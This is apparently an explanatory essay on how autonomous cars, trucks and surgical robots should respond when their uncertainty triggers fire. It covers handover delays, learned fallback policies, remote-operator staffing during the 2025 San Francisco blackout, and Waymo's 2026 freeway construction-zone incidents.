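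The car also has to check that the driver is available by detecting at least two signs in the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a head movement or an input to the controls. A driver who gives these signs is awake but may not know what is happening on the road. The operator in the Uber crash, for example, was awake but not watching the road.

### Handing control back to a surgeon

Holding still can be unsafe for a surgical robot, even though a surgeon is usually nearby and no traffic is approaching from behind, because the patient's tissue keeps moving. A ventilator set to 12 breaths a minute moves the tissue every 5 seconds, which could cause a tear if the robot is rigidly holding a needle halfway through it. A leaking blood vessel will also keep bleeding while the robot is stopped.

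Retracting the instruments can also cause damage. A curved needle has to come out along its curve, so pulling it straight back could tear the tissue. If an instrument is pressing on a bleeding vessel or holding an organ aside, withdrawing it could be worse than holding it still. The right response depends on the stage of the operation, which the robot may not recognise, as happened in Yee and colleagues' rabbit operations.

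Returning control to the surgeon avoids that choice if the surgeon is ready. However, no one appears to have published a measurement of how long a surgeon takes to regain control from an autonomous robot. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls time the most crucial factor in a surgical handover but finds that studies of surgical automation rarely test handovers. It also warns that surgeons may lose track of the operation while the robot works and may lose skill if they seldom have to step in.

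The nearest measurement comes from an industrial robot that tightens bolts. In 20 trials reported in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an operator needed 3 to 10 seconds to take control through a hand controller after the robot had stopped. A patient on a ventilator at 12 breaths a minute could take two breaths in 10 seconds. A surgeon might be faster if already at the console, or slower if turned away to speak to a nurse. Thompson and colleagues' handovers don't show whether such a delay is safe, because they took place on dead tissue.

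A team could instead let the surgeon decide when to step in. Thompson and colleagues point out that this requires constant attention and an accurate guess about what the robot will do next. Experience may not lead people to intervene earlier. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people watched a mobile robot and decided when to stop it. Novices reacted to clear signs such as stalling or getting close to an obstacle. More experienced users waited until nearer the point of failure because they expected the robot to solve the problem itself. A surgeon who trusts the robot might wait too.

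Handing over also fails if the robot is broken. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergencies in robotic surgery, describes stuck needle holders and lost communication between the surgeon's console and the robot's arms. These faults can force the team to finish the operation another way or end it. An alarm that returns control to the console is useless in these cases, and the team needs a practised plan for removing the robot.

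### Fallback policies that learn

A fixed response such as braking is easy to test but can't suit every situation. Engineers can instead train a second policy to take over after an alarm.

Developers could train a fallback policy for the highway truck by recording the simulated states in which the trigger fires and starting each training run from one of them. The policy would get a reward of 1 for reaching a safe stop, 0 for a crash, and nothing for speed or progress. Without discounting, its Q-value for an action would estimate the probability of reaching a safe stop after that action. If braking in the lane had a Q-value of 0.80 and moving to the hard shoulder had one of 0.95, the truck would move to the shoulder.

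The fallback policy is needed most in unfamiliar situations, where its own Q-values may be wrong. Suppose the main policy would crash in 40 of 100 situations that trigger an alarm. If the fallback policy crashes in 5 of them, it prevents up to 35 crashes. But if it learned in the same simulator as the main policy, it may lack experience of the same situations. A fallback that crashes in 45 would make the truck less safe. A second uncertainty trigger could detect some of those cases, but engineers would still need to decide what the truck should do when it fires.

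Changing the trigger also changes the situations the fallback policy has to handle. A higher threshold delays the alarm, so the truck may be closer to the obstacle than it ever was in the fallback's training. The engineers would then have to retrain and retest the trigger and fallback together.

A more limited design lets the network choose only among a few responses that engineers wrote by hand and tested separately, such as braking, continuing slowly and pulling over. This prevents the network from producing a dangerous new manoeuvre, but it can still choose the wrong response, as Cruise's software did. The driving studies by Hoel, Zhou, Yu, Abouelazm and their colleagues all used hand-written fallbacks, so they provide no evidence on whether a learned one would do better.

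### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected nearly a third of the city and, according to Fortune (2025), up to 130,000 customers. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may occasionally send remote staff a request to confirm that it is making the safest choice.

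The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and Waymo acknowledges that delayed answers contributed to congestion. Videos showed several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

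Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that the stopped robotaxis also blocked each other, and that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. If an operator answers a car at the back of a line before the one at the front, the car at the back still can't move and the operator's time is wasted. Staff who answer each car separately may not notice this.

Waymo designed the confirmation checks for its early operations, when it had fewer cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of confirmation requests, but it also removes a check in some cases where the car would have been wrong.

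### How many operators a fleet needs

Suppose a company runs 2,500 cars, each car asks for help once every two hours, and each answer takes one minute. The fleet then sends 1,250 requests an hour, which keep

$$\frac{1{,}250 \times 1}{60} \approx 21$$

operators busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number of busy operators typically varies by about 5 in either direction and almost never exceeds 40.

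In a blackout, many cars meet the same problem at once. If requests rise tenfold, the company needs about 208 operators. Waymo reported in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The number on duty during the blackout may have been different, and the request rates in this example are assumptions. Under those assumptions, 70 operators would be more than enough on an ordinary day but only a third of the number needed in the surge.

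During the surge in this example, each of the 2,500 cars needs an answer every 12 minutes, but the 70 operators answer only 70 requests a minute, so each car gets one about every 36 minutes. Once the queue has built up, a car spends about 24 minutes of every 36 waiting. If cars stand still while they wait, about 1,660 of them are blocking the streets at any moment.

An uncertainty trigger could easily cause such a surge. Cars in a fleet usually run copies of the same software, so a situation unfamiliar to one is unfamiliar to all. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary days is therefore a poor guide to the rate on the worst day. A fixed budget for requests, like Hoque and colleagues', would keep operators from being overloaded but leave more cars to act without help.

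The company could hire 208 operators, but about nine in ten would be idle on a normal day. It could also let one operator instruct every car in a district at once, for example to treat dark signals as four-way stops. That would clear the queue quickly, but a mistaken instruction would affect all of those cars.

Remote advice can't solve every stoppage, either. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle. In Wuhan in 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted in traffic. If 100 stopped cars each needed a visit, ten crews spending 20 minutes per car would take more than three hours to clear them. A stop that is a minimal risk condition for one car can therefore be a serious hazard when a whole fleet stops, especially if the cars block ambulances or strand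 passengers in fast traffic.

Senator Markey's office questioned seven US companies about their remote assistance in 2026. It argues that a driverless vehicle needs much stricter safeguards than one with a human backup behind the wheel. The blackout supports that argument, because a driver on board could have moved a waiting car without joining a queue for remote assistance.

### Cars that drove on

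Other incidents involve cars that kept going when they should have stopped or turned away. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other cities.

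According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June after its software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. The November incidents happened after Waymo had made corrections. A passenger in one of the May incidents said the car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights.

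Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one covers cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted, and it was still working on a remedy. The other recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

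These incidents don't show whether the cars were uncertain, so they may not be missed alarms. The software might have confidently mistaken a closed lane for an open one, or it might have detected something unusual and continued anyway. A better uncertainty estimate would help only in the first case, and a better response to uncertainty would help only in the second.

Remote staff are a weak safeguard against either error. Waymo says they respond only to requests and don't continuously monitor its vehicles. If a car enters a closed lane with low uncertainty and doesn't request help, the remote assistance system won't prompt anyone to check on it.

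If the cars had stopped or asked for help more readily, some might have stayed out of the construction zones, but they would have sent even more requests during the blackout. The threshold for stopping or asking should therefore differ between the two situations. A car can usually get through a dark junction by going slowly and taking its turn, but a car that continues into a closed freeway lane can kill a worker, so many more false alarms are acceptable on the freeway.

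Even then, the alarm has to come before the car enters the zone, while it is on the open road and can slow down, change lanes or take an exit. Once the car is inside, stopping may put it in the path of construction vehicles, and driving on takes it past the workers.
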